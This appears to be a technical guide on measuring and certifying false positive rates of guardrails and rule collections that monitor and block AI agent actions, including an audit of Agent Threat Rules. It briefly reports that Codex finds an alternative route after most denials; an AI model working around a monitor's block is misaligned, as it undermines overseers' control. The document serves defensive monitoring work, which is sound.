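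The most serious error for a certificate comes from checking labels only after the rules have run. If reviewers recheck only the samples that triggered a rule and reclassify some as attacks, the count of false positives can only go down. If one sample in 500 triggered a rule, reclassifying it lowers the limit from 0.945% to about 0.6%. Reviewers should settle the labels before the test. If they have to revisit them, they should review the flagged samples mixed with others, without knowing which were flagged.

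### When the traffic changes

A corpus that matched the traffic when the team collected it gradually stops matching it. One rule that coding agents set off in the Sophos data was more than five years old. It was written to catch malicious scripts that disguise their commands with a particular kind of string formatting. Agents now produce similar formatting in ordinary work, and Sophos has had to tighten the rule. A benign corpus from the year the rule was released would have contained no such commands.

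Agent behavior can also change quickly and without a visible cause. Leong measured the classifier's false positive rate twice on harmless tasks that involved sharing a document. For one model, the rate differed by a factor of about 44 between the two dates, although the classifier was the same. The agents' tendency to complete the task had changed, which changed the number of sessions that could trigger an alarm. Leong could not determine why, because neither test had recorded the exact model version.

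The formula for missing traffic also applies to new traffic. Suppose the company gives its agents a calendar tool that soon accounts for 1% of events, or 3,000 a day. The corpus contains no calendar entries, so the limit for all traffic rises from 0.6% to 1.6%. For a collection certified at 0.01%, the new tool alone could produce a hundred times the permitted number of wrongful blocks.

The team should store the date, model version, agent software and tool with every sample, so that when one of these changes, it can see which traffic the old samples no longer cover. A new tool mostly adds a stratum, and the team can run the rules in log-only mode on that tool's events until it has tested enough of them. A new model may change every stratum, because it can call the same tools in a different order. If it does, the team needs a new random sample of all traffic.

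## Continuing the test on live traffic

Testing on live traffic is the easiest way to get a random sample of the agents' traffic. In log-only mode, the rules run on every live event, and the software records each firing without blocking anything. The events come from the right agents, tools and users in the right proportions, and every event that arrives after the rules are finished is fresh.

### Why log-only testing is cheap

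Building a benign corpus means labelling every sample. In log-only mode, people label only the events on which a rule fired, because the other events cannot be false positives. The count of harmless events may then include attacks that the rules missed, but with three attacks a day among 300,000 events, this makes no practical difference.

The company's 0.01% limit requires 29,956 clean events, and labelling them at ten seconds each would take 83 hours. In log-only mode, a collection with a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce only about three false positives for reviewers to check among that many events.

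The agents produce enough events in about two and a half hours, but the team should log for longer because even a full day's traffic can miss weekly and rare jobs. Counting whole sessions to allow for clustering requires no extra traffic.

### What goes wrong with hourly checks

The exact bound is valid for only one check, at a sample size chosen beforehand. But a live test has no fixed end, so the team will be tempted to keep checking the bound and switch on blocking when it looks low enough.

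Suppose the collection's true rate is exactly 0.01%. The team recalculates the exact bound every hour and starts blocking once the bound is no higher than 0.01%. The collection has at most a 5% chance of passing any single check, but its chance of passing at least once is about 7% after eight hours and nearly 10% after twelve. If the team never stops checking, the collection is certain to pass eventually.

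Restarting the count after each firing is much worse. If the team waits for a run of 29,956 clean events, the same collection has about an 80% chance of producing one within a day.

People who run online experiments have the same problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" when users make decisions while continuously monitoring a test. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys with no true effect, checking after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. Conventional tests had a false positive rate far above the nominal 5%, while the rate for tests designed for repeated checks stayed below 5%. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha et al., 2023) describes how Adobe built such methods into its commercial testing service.

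The one exception is a test that ends permanently at the first false positive. In that case, the team can check 3/n as often as it likes. A collection above the limit can pass only if no rule fires during the first 29,956 events, and the chance of that is below 5% no matter how often the team checks. On live traffic, though, the team will nearly always want to continue after a false positive, and for that it needs a different bound.

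### A bound that holds at every check

The usual construction compares one candidate rate p with an average over many rates. At rate p, the probability of n clean events is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all rates from 0% to 100% with equal weight, which is called a uniform mixture, the probability is 1/(n + 1). The ratio of the two is

R = 1 / ((n + 1) · (1 − p)^n)

If p is the true rate, this ratio starts at 1, and its expected value after the next event always equals its present value. (When rules fire, the formula for R changes but this property remains.) *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) proves this for a general version of the ratio. Ville's inequality, which *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) states in full, then says that R has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore rule out every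 rate for which R is 20 or more. The remaining rates satisfy

(1 − p)^n > 0.05 / (n + 1)

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that p is never greater than −ln(1 − p), gives the always-valid bound:

p ≤ ln((n + 1) / 0.05) / n

This is well above 3/n, partly because the uniform mixture puts nearly all its weight on rates far higher than those of any usable rule. For an upper bound, the team can instead spread the weight evenly over the rates below p. With x = n · p, the ratio for a clean record is approximately (e^x − 1)/x. It reaches 20 at x = 4.51, so the bound is about 4.5/n. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives a more general one-sided mixture.

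| Clean events | 3/n | Uniform mixture | One-sided mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60% | 1.84% | 0.90% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.044% | 0.015% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 0.0052% | 0.0015% |

To certify a false positive rate of 0.01% when the rule never fires, the company needs about 149,000 events with the uniform mixture but only 45,100, or 3.6 hours of traffic, with the one-sided mixture. With the one-sided bound, it can still certify that rate after some false positives, but it needs about 68,500 events in total after one and about 88,500 after two. Over a full day, it can certify 0.01% with up to 15 false positives. A test fixed in advance at 300,000 events would allow 20, so being able to check at any time lowers the limit by only five.

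### Widening enforcement in stages

Rules that only log don't stop attacks. If there are three attacks a day and the rules would have caught them all, a week in log-only mode lets 21 through. The team can reduce that number by starting to block in a small share of sessions and increasing the share as the bound on the false positive rate falls.

After 4,510 clean events, the one-sided bound is 0.1%. If the company then blocks in a randomly chosen 10% of sessions, those sessions contain about 30,000 events a day, so the bound on wrongful blocks is 30 a day, which equals the budget. After 22,550 clean events, the bound is 0.02% and the company can block in half of all sessions, and after 45,100 it can block in all of them. The random choice matters because volunteers for early enforcement may do different work from everyone else.

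In practice, vendors move more slowly and rely on more than a count. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how Cisco releases text patterns and classifiers that protect language models. A new pattern goes through three stages:

1. Cisco runs it on all the prompts in its database and inspects every difference from the previous set of patterns.
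2. In a staging environment, Cisco scans a large set of prompts again with the complete guardrail.
3. Cisco rolls it out gradually to customers, with an optional period in shadow mode, its name for log-only mode.

New classifiers always go through shadow mode and take several days to weeks to release, because retraining can change a classifier's behavior in unexpected places. Cisco installs each new version alongside the deployed one, which it never edits, and then moves customers over, so it can move them back immediately. The paper reports no false positive rate from production, so it is evidence that the procedure is workable, but not of how many wrongful blocks it prevents.

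### After a rule fires

Suppose a rule fires after 40,000 clean events, shortly before the company would have reached its target. The team then works through four steps:

1. Label the event, counting it as a false positive unless the reviewer can show that it was an attack.
2. Update the bound. One false positive raises it from 0.011% to 0.017%.
3. Narrow the rule, or return it to log-only mode.
4. Decide which of the earlier events still count as evidence.

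Removing or narrowing a rule cannot raise the collection's false positive rate, so the 40,000 events and the false positive still count. The company needs another 28,500 events in which no rule fires, which is a little over two hours of traffic.

A rewritten rule needs different treatment if it can fire on events that the old version ignored. The team can replay it on recorded traffic to catch a bad rewrite quickly. But if the author consulted that traffic while editing, a clean replay is only a preliminary check and doesn't count as a fresh test. The new version should then log without blocking, with its event count restarted at zero, while the other rules continue to block.

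### Rollback and re-certification

An update can also make a good guardrail much worse. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), which cites OpenAI's release notes, describes a change to the instructions of the model that reviews actions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After the change, released in version 0.144.0 on July 9, 2026, the model flagged ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the previous instructions on July 13.

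A team can set a rollback rule in advance with the same kind of ratio. Suppose the company wants to know quickly if an update has raised the rate from 0.01% to 0.1%. The ratio of the two probabilities starts at 1, grows tenfold with each false positive and shrinks by about 0.09% with each clean event. If the company rolls back when the ratio reaches 20, it does so when

- the second false positive comes within about 1,790 events of the update,
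- the third within about 4,340, or
- the fourth within about 6,900, and so on.

If the true rate is still 0.01% or lower, the chance of ever rolling back by mistake is at most 5%. If it is 0.1%, the company would typically roll back within about 15 minutes, provided reviewers label the firings that fast. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) similarly monitors deployed models using confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid at every check.

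The count should restart with each version. If the collection produced no false positives for nine days and an update then raised the rate to 0.1% for one day, the ten-day average would be 0.01%, despite 300 wrongful blocks on the last day. Methods that allow the rate to vary over time, including those in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, bound the average rate so far, not the current rate.

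How much of the test the team has to repeat depends on the change. If the rules change, the team can replay recorded traffic and review only the events on which the new version fires and the old one did not. If the model changes, the team has to collect new traffic, because the new model would have made different tool calls from the recorded ones. During collection, the rules can run in log-only mode or block in a small share of sessions. If the team adds a tool or a rule, only that tool's events or that rule need to go back to log-only mode.

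A retrained classifier falls in between, because its scores change even if the traffic does not. Berlin recalibrates each release on harmless traffic so that a calibrated score of 0.5 always corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%, which lets customers keep their thresholds. Cisco warns that policies combining several detectors still need their own measurement, which is expected because false positives add up across rules.

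A guardrail may need to be re-certified often. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the security company Sangfor had to extend its guardrail to 15 new kinds of attack between April and June 2026, and that an automated system handled 14 of them. A claim covering all 14 releases would require dividing the 5% error allowance among them, as for repeated attempts.

### Error rates from production

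AI laboratories have published several error rates from real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's filters against requests for help with weapons. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals.

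Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a successor in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Their paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also reports live refusal rates of 0.036% to 0.073% for three earlier systems. They had set the thresholds of those systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The offline rate was therefore 1.4 to 2.8 times the live rates, but a team can't count on its own offline rate being an overestimate.

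These rates count every flag, and some of the refusals may have been correct. They can still serve as upper bounds on the false positive rate, because every false positive is also a flag.

Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's auto mode on 10,000 agent tool calls. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's equivalent on requests that its employees had approved in March 2026. The reviewer model accepted 99.1% of them, so the apparent false positive rate was 0.9%. Some of those refusals may have been right, because users approve nearly everything. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a false positive rate below 1% in production.

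| Guardrail | Sample | Observed rate | Exact two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 5,000 conversations | 0.38% | 0.23% to 0.59% |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | 10,000 tool calls | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Successor system (Cunningham and colleagues) | Size not given | 0.05% | Not computable |
| Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Size not given | 0.9% | Not computable |
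| *Persona Guardrail* | Size not given | Below 1% | Not computable |

The interval for auto mode assumes 40 wrongful blocks because Anthropic gives a rounded percentage. Its one-sided upper bound is 0.52%, only slightly lower than the 0.6% for a rule that never fired on 500 samples. But the larger test also gives a lower bound, so auto mode's rate on this traffic is almost certainly not close to zero.

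The upper bound on a refusal rate depends on the sample size as well as the observed rate. An observed rate of 0.05% could be five refusals in 10,000 queries, with an upper bound of 0.105%, or 5,000 in ten million, with a bound of about 0.051%. Cunningham and colleagues had a month of traffic from a popular model, so their sample was probably large, but readers can't calculate the bound without knowing its size.

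Auto mode's miss rates are less certain than its false positive rate. It missed 17% of 52 real cases, with an interval of 8% to 30%, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, with an interval of about 4% to 7%.

### Private, mislabelled and missing traffic

Recorded traffic contains private messages and business secrets, but counting false positives requires very little of it. When a rule doesn't fire on an event, the software can add one to a counter and store no text. Reviewers need to see only the events on which a rule fires. If some customers forbid even that, the team can count all of those customers' firings as false positives, and the bound will still be valid.

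Replay is harder to reconcile with privacy because it requires the full text. Swanda and colleagues use customer prompts only where the customer allows it, and otherwise look for higher flag rates on synthetic or previously captured prompts. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, session transcripts stay on the user's machine by default, and the user can have Codex analyze them before changing a policy. Requiring consent also changes which users are sampled. Anthropic studied harmful actions in real sessions using only accounts that had opted in to data use, and people who opt in may work differently from those who don't.

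Reviewers see only firings, and each false positive they mistake for an attack lowers the count. The effect is small if such mistakes are rare. If reviewers mislabel 10% of false positives as attacks, the team should divide its bound by 0.9, which raises it from 0.01% to 0.011%. The team can estimate this share by slipping known false positives into the review queue. For a benign corpus, by contrast, Swanda and colleagues consider a labelling error rate unworkable if it exceeds the desired false positive rate. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack as a false alarm, which makes the bound too high but leaves the attack undiscovered. Anthropic's experiment with swapped commands suggests that this may well be the more common error.

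Blocking changes the traffic the team is trying to measure, as with Codex's retries in the Sophos data. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of all denials. But until a rule first fires, a session runs the same way whether or not the rules block, so the share of sessions with at least one false positive is comparable in blocking and log-only modes. The company could leave a random 5% of sessions in log-only mode to see what happens when a rule fires without blocking. With three attacks a day, that would let through about one attack a week, which may be too many for an agent that can move money.

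A new deployment has no traffic to log. OpenAI and Anthropic both tested on their own employees, which is a sensible start, but software engineers at an AI company use agents differently from, say, lawyers. A small deployment also gathers evidence slowly. At 2,000 events a day, collecting 45,100 clean events takes more than three weeks. But a deployment that small may not need a limit as strict as 0.01%, which would allow only one wrongful block every five days. If its users can tolerate one a day, the limit can be 0.05%, which requires about 9,000 clean events, or four and a half days of traffic.

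## Auditing a published false positive rate and writing the certificate

A team that wants to use someone else's rules can check their published false positive rates with the same steps. Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is a good collection to practice on because it publishes more about its false positives than most projects do. ATR's README for version 3.5.0, from June 2026, covers 652 rules and lists Microsoft, Cisco and Gen Digital (Norton's parent company) among their adopters. It also contains three false positive rates that a prospective user might quote.

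| Rules that ran | Test | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ("hunt") | Benchmark of 498 skill files | 0.20% |
| All ("hunt") | 65,000 harmless samples | about 9% |
| Mature rules ("enforce") | The same 65,000 samples | about 0.24% |

### Which rules, which unit, which action

ATR groups its rules into lanes. The enforce lane, meant for automatic blocking, runs only rules marked stable and adds a second check based on embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. The alert lane adds rules still in testing and is meant for human analysts, but ATR gives no false positive rate for it. The hunt lane, which is the default, runs every rule that is not deprecated and is meant for advice and evaluation.

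Both the 0.20% and the 9% come from the hunt lane, so a difference in lanes cannot explain the gap. A company that installed ATR, kept the default and blocked on every firing would be using the rules in a way the project does not recommend. If the company in the running example did this and its traffic resembled the 65,000 samples, it would get 27,000 wrongful blocks a day. The enforce lane would produce 720, which is still 24 times the company's budget of 30.

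The units are less clear, because the benchmark counts skill files and the README doesn't specify whether the 65,000 samples are files, prompts or tool outputs. A rate per file is a poor estimate of a rate per event, since an agent may load one skill and then make thirty tool calls.

The false positive rate also depends on the severity at which a finding counts. *SkillGate* reports a separate "block-grade" rate, the share of harmless files that a scanner flags at high or critical severity, because a policy based on severity would block only those files. ATR also assigns severities to its rules but doesn't break down its published rates by severity.

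### Recovering the counts

For the skill benchmark, ATR's table lists 498 samples, 100% recall (the share of attacks caught), 97.0% precision and a false positive rate of 0.20%. It omits the number of firings and the number of harmless files, but an auditor can work them out.

One firing among about 500 files gives 0.20%, and two would give about 0.40%. If the rules caught all M malicious files and fired wrongly once, the precision is

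M / (M + 1)

Only M = 32 gives 97.0% after rounding, since 31/32 is 96.9% and 33/34 is 97.1%. That leaves 466 harmless files. Lin (2026) reports an older result that supports this split. An earlier version with 108 rules had no false positives on the 498 samples and a recall of 96.9%, which matches 31 out of 32.

But one firing in 466 is 0.21%, not 0.20%. ATR apparently divided by all 498 files, including the malicious ones. This makes almost no difference here, but it would halve the rate on a test set that was half attacks. The repository has a file for each measurement and a script that reruns the benchmark, so an auditor can check the inferred counts against the real ones.

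For one firing in 466 samples, the exact two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 1.19%. With 498 samples, the limit would be 1.11%. The one-sided 95% upper bound for 466 samples is 1.01%, five times the published rate.

The same arithmetic can reveal mistakes. PINT is a set of 850 prompts, some attacks and some harmless. The README for version 3.0.5, on Socket's package page, gives a precision of 99.7% on PINT and a false positive rate of 0.0%. Precision below 100% requires at least one false positive, so one of the two figures had to be wrong. In the README for version 2.2.1, the false positive column for PINT contained 62.7%, which was the recall. Version 3.5.0 gives 0.25%, which fits one false positive in about 400 harmless prompts.

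### Zeros from tests without harmless samples

Sixteen of the nineteen rows in ATR's results table show a false positive rate of 0.0%. Together they cover 20,969 samples. A reader who took these for benign samples would calculate an upper bound of 0.014% on the false positive rate, close to the company's target.

Many of these test sets contain only attacks, so the false positive rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. ATR records it as 0, according to a note under the table. The 100% precision in these rows is also automatic, because there are no harmless samples for a rule to flag wrongly. The rules caught none of the 3,280 reworded attacks in PromptBench, yet the table still shows 100% precision and no false positives.

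Some of the sixteen rows may include harmless samples, such as the project's self-test, and the table doesn't distinguish a measured zero from an undefined rate. A dash would be clearer for an undefined rate.

### Why the rates differ by a factor of 45

If the hunt rules misfired on 9% of harmless skill files, they should have flagged about 42 of the 466. The chance of flagging at most one would be less than 1 in 10^17. Clustering could make this plausible only if it were so strong that the 466 files carried no more information than about 60 independent ones. The rules therefore fire less often on the benchmark than on the 65,000 samples, and the auditor has to find out why.

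Most of the rules may never have run on the skill files. Each ATR rule names the kind of input it inspects, and the specification forbids running a rule for skills on an agent's exchanges with its tools, or the reverse. The 0.20% may therefore describe only a fraction of the 652 rules. This probably explains some of the gap, but the PINT result suggests it doesn't explain all of it. PINT consists of prompts, which the other kind of rule inspects, and the rate there was also about one in 400, with a two-sided upper limit of 1.4%.

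The 65,000 samples may also contain more text that resembles attacks. A code review shows how this can matter. In *threats*, Lin proposed seven new ATR rules for Sage, Gen Digital's security tool for AI agents, and reported no false positives on 432 harmless skills. The reviewer, Vaclav Belak, objected to three of the rules. One fired on words such as "user-supplied" near file paths, another on JavaScript functions that run generated code, and the third on the punctuation of ordinary shell scripts. Belak doubted that the 432 samples resembled the work of people who write code with an agent. Lin agreed and withdrew the three rules. The clean test had not settled whether the rules would misfire on such work, though neither Lin nor Belak measured a rate there.

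The third possibility is that ATR tuned its rules on the benchmark. The published history makes this hard to dismiss:

| Rules in the collection | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 96.9% | 100% | 0% |
| 113 | 100% | 97% | 0.20% |
| 419 | 100% | 97% | 0.20% |
| 652 | 100% | 97% | 0.20% |

*The Collapse of Trust* (2026), ATR's research paper, reports the 113-rule results. ATR has since added more than 500 rules with no additional false positives on this benchmark, although the whole collection flags 9% of the larger corpus. Many of the new rules were added recently and automatically. Two package pages from the security company Snyk, *agent-threat-rules@2.1.2* and *agent-threat-rules@2.1.5*, show 464 rules at version 3.3.1 and 651 at version 3.4.0. According to ATR's website, an automated process expanded the collection from 462 rules to 652 by turning newly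 caught attacks into patterns.

Lin has also edited rules in response to benign samples. One rule in the Sage contribution first fired on 14 of the 432 harmless skills, and Lin narrowed it until it fired on none. According to ATR's page for contributors, confirmed false positives become new negative test cases. This is good practice, but samples used to edit a rule are no longer a fresh test of it. The 432 skills can't be the whole benign part of the 498-file benchmark, because the remaining 66 files would not fit the published precision, but some of the skills may still be in the benchmark.

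A scan of public registries gives some evidence on the other side. ATR ran its 113-rule version on 96,096 skills. It flagged 1,302 of them, or 1.35%, and the README counts 751 as confirmed malware. If all the other 551 were harmless, the false positive rate was about 0.6%, which is compatible with the benchmark. (The website gives 552 confirmed cases instead of 751. But it also attributes 703 skills to three attackers, so the README's figure fits better.)

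An auditor should also check whether the scan used the same rules throughout, because none of the 36,378 skills from the ClawHub registry set off a rule, compared with 2.2% of those from OpenClaw. Leaving ClawHub out raises the estimate to 0.9%. That would still agree with the benchmark, but the scan result predates more than 500 of the current rules.

These explanations predict different results, so a few inexpensive checks could separate them.

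| Check | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Split the 65,000 samples by kind of input | Low rate on skill files, high rate elsewhere | Different content or different rules, rather than tuning |
| Run all 652 rules on the 96,096 skills again | Flag rate well above 1.35% | Tuning on the benchmark |
| Run the old 113 rules on the 65,000 samples | Already several percent flagged | Harder content |

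The second check needs no labels at first, because a flag rate that stayed near 1.35% would show that the new rules seldom fire on skills. Until ATR or someone else runs these checks, users should not treat 1.2% as a limit for the collection. That limit would be valid only for harmless skill files like the 466, and only if nobody had used those files to choose or edit the rules.

Independent tests don't settle the question yet. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* found that Cisco's skill-scanner, using only static analysis, flagged 71 of 591 harmless skills, or 12.0%. According to ATR's README, the scanner includes ATR's full rule pack. But the study didn't separate ATR's rules from Cisco's, so the 12.0% can't be attributed to either. The sample also included 34 skills that another dataset had originally labelled malicious, which makes it harder to classify than an ordinary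 sample.

### Was the enforce lane chosen on the same samples?

The enforce lane's rate of 0.24% corresponds to about 156 firings in 65,000 samples. If the samples were fresh and independent, the one-sided 95% bound would be about 0.27%, so random variation is a minor concern.

Reuse of the samples is a bigger problem. ATR calls the 65,000 samples a "benign gate", which suggests that the project uses them to decide which rules to trust. If it used them to choose the stable rules or to set the threshold of the embedding check, the 0.24% partly reflects that choice. *SkillGate* discloses a similar problem in one of its comparisons. It reports a rival scanner's rate of 0.73% at an "oracle-optimal" threshold, meaning one chosen using the correct answers.

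The large corpus limits the problem. If a gate dropped every rule that fired on any of 65,000 samples, the rules that survived from 652 candidates could still have a combined false positive rate as high as 0.37% on average. With 466 samples, the same formula gives 51%. The enforce lane evidently tolerates some firings, so 0.37% indicates only the scale of the problem, but it is higher than the published rate.

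Dates would largely answer the question. The auditor can check ATR's changelog and repository history for when each rule became stable, when the project set the threshold and when it collected the samples. If the samples came first, the auditor should ask for a new test. On 5,000 fresh harmless samples, a true rate of 0.24% would produce about 12 firings and twice that rate about 24, a difference that is usually large enough to tell the two rates apart.

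An auditor also has to check that the detection rate and the false positive rate come from the same lane. According to the README, the enforce lane catches fewer attacks, but the results table covers the default hunt lane. The 97.2% recall that ATR reports on a collection of jailbreak prompts therefore doesn't belong with the enforce lane's 0.24% false positive rate. Rules that rarely fire can easily achieve a low false positive rate. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, ClawHub's own scanner flagged none of the 591 harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

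ATR deserves credit for disclosing enough to make this audit possible. It tells users to report rates by lane and never as a single overall figure. Each row of its results table lists the version tested and the date, and the project keeps older measurements. It also publishes the unflattering 9% beside the 0.24%, both on its website and in the README.

### A model certificate

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* comes close to a good short report. It gives the count and interval for SkillFortify, the method used to calculate the interval, the target rate (below 5%) and the minimum severity at which a finding counts as a false positive (medium). It also acknowledges its main weakness, which is that the benign skills were generated.

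A certificate for rules that block live work also has to cover issues such as reuse, missing traffic and expiry. After running its rules in log-only mode for a week, the company in the running example could write one like this.

| Entry | Certificate |
|---|---|
| Claim | The blocking rules together fire on at most 0.01% of harmless events, at 95 percent confidence |
| Rules | Collection 4.2, all 400 rules, final on November 6, 2026 |
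| Unit | One event: a prompt, a tool call, a tool output or a skill file |
| Action | Block the event |
| Source and dates | Live traffic of the company's own agents, November 9 to 15, 2026, in log-only mode |
| Sampling | One event drawn at random from each of 70,000 sessions of 30 events |
| Independence | One event per session. A nightly report job supplies about 1% of the sessions, and these are nearly identical |
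| Plan | Pass with at most two firings, fixed on November 6 |
| Firings | One, on a password reset email. A reviewer confirmed that it was harmless |
| Software errors | None. The plan counts any event that the rules failed to process as a firing |
| Upper bound | 0.0068%, exact, one-sided, 95 percent |
| History of reuse | First attempt. Nobody used this traffic to write, edit or select rules |
| Not covered | The calendar tool, added on November 20, which stays in log-only mode |
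| Expiry | February 15, 2027, or earlier if the model, the agent software or the rules change |

At the upper bound, the rules would wrongly block about 20 events a day, within the budget of 30. The single firing doesn't weaken the claim, because the plan allowed for it and the bound includes it.

The sampling entry matters because the 70,000 sessions contain 2.1 million events, and a certificate based on all of them would look far stronger but would not account for clustering. Drawing one event from each session avoids this problem. It also gives every event the same chance of selection, because every session in the example has 30 events. If session lengths varied, the team would have to correct for the unequal chances.

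Earlier reuse can change the result. Suppose this were the company's second attempt, for which it had reserved a quarter of its 5% error allowance, or 1.25%. The same single firing would give a bound of 0.0091%, still below the limit, but a second firing would have meant failure.

The certificate needs a separate entry for software errors because a rule that crashes doesn't fire. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, one scanner failed on 53 skills, and the study left these out of its rates. All 53 were malicious, so the scanner's false positive rate was unaffected. In another test, the failures could fall on long, messy benign documents, where rules are perhaps most likely to misfire.

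The expiry date is a matter of judgment. Three months is reasonable for a company whose agents change slowly, but a certificate will rarely last that long at a company that switches models every few weeks. Removing or narrowing a rule doesn't end the certificate.

### Correcting a one-line claim

In a message proposing its rules to the Sage team, ATR summarized an earlier test in one line. The table compares that line with a version that the published results support.

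| As published | Corrected |
|---|---|
| "Tested on: 53,577 real-world MCP skills, 0% FP on clean content." | The 108 rules flagged 946 of 53,577 public skills (1.77%). Nobody had labelled all of these skills, so the scan gives no false positive rate. On a separate benchmark, the rules fired on none of about 466 harmless skills, for a 95 percent upper bound of 0.64% if the files were independent and played no part in writing the rules. |

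The published line gives a false positive rate alongside a large sample count, but those samples can't establish that rate. Lin's abstract for the scan also claims a 0% rate. To support that claim, someone would have had to confirm that all 946 flagged skills were malicious. In ATR's later, larger scan, the README lists 751 of 1,302 flagged skills as confirmed malware. If "clean content" meant skills on which no rule fired, the rate would be zero by definition. ATR's current README is more careful. It states that the registry scan has no verified labels and gives a flag rate instead of a false positive rate.

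The corrected version is longer and less impressive, but a buyer can compare it with a target rate. If the conditions hold, it meets a target of 1% but not 0.1%.

### Checklist for a reviewer

1. Find the number of harmless samples and the number of firings. If the report omits them, try to recover them from the precision and recall.
2. Recalculate the upper bound, and note whether the published one is one-sided or two-sided.
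3. Confirm that the false positive rate and the detection rate come from the same rules, version and settings.
4. Compare the unit and the action with the intended use. A rate per file or per alert is not a rate per blocked event.
5. Ask who saw the samples before the rules were final, and how many attempts the team made.
6. Look for duplicates and shared sources. In one dataset of malicious skills that *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* used, removing duplicates reduced 703 skills to 193.
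7. List the kinds of traffic that the samples leave out, and assume that the rules might fire on all of it.
8. Check how the test counted errors, disputed labels and samples that somebody removed.
9. Check whether the rules, the model or the tools have changed since the test.
10. If an important answer is missing, run the rules in log-only mode on the organization's own traffic before letting them block.
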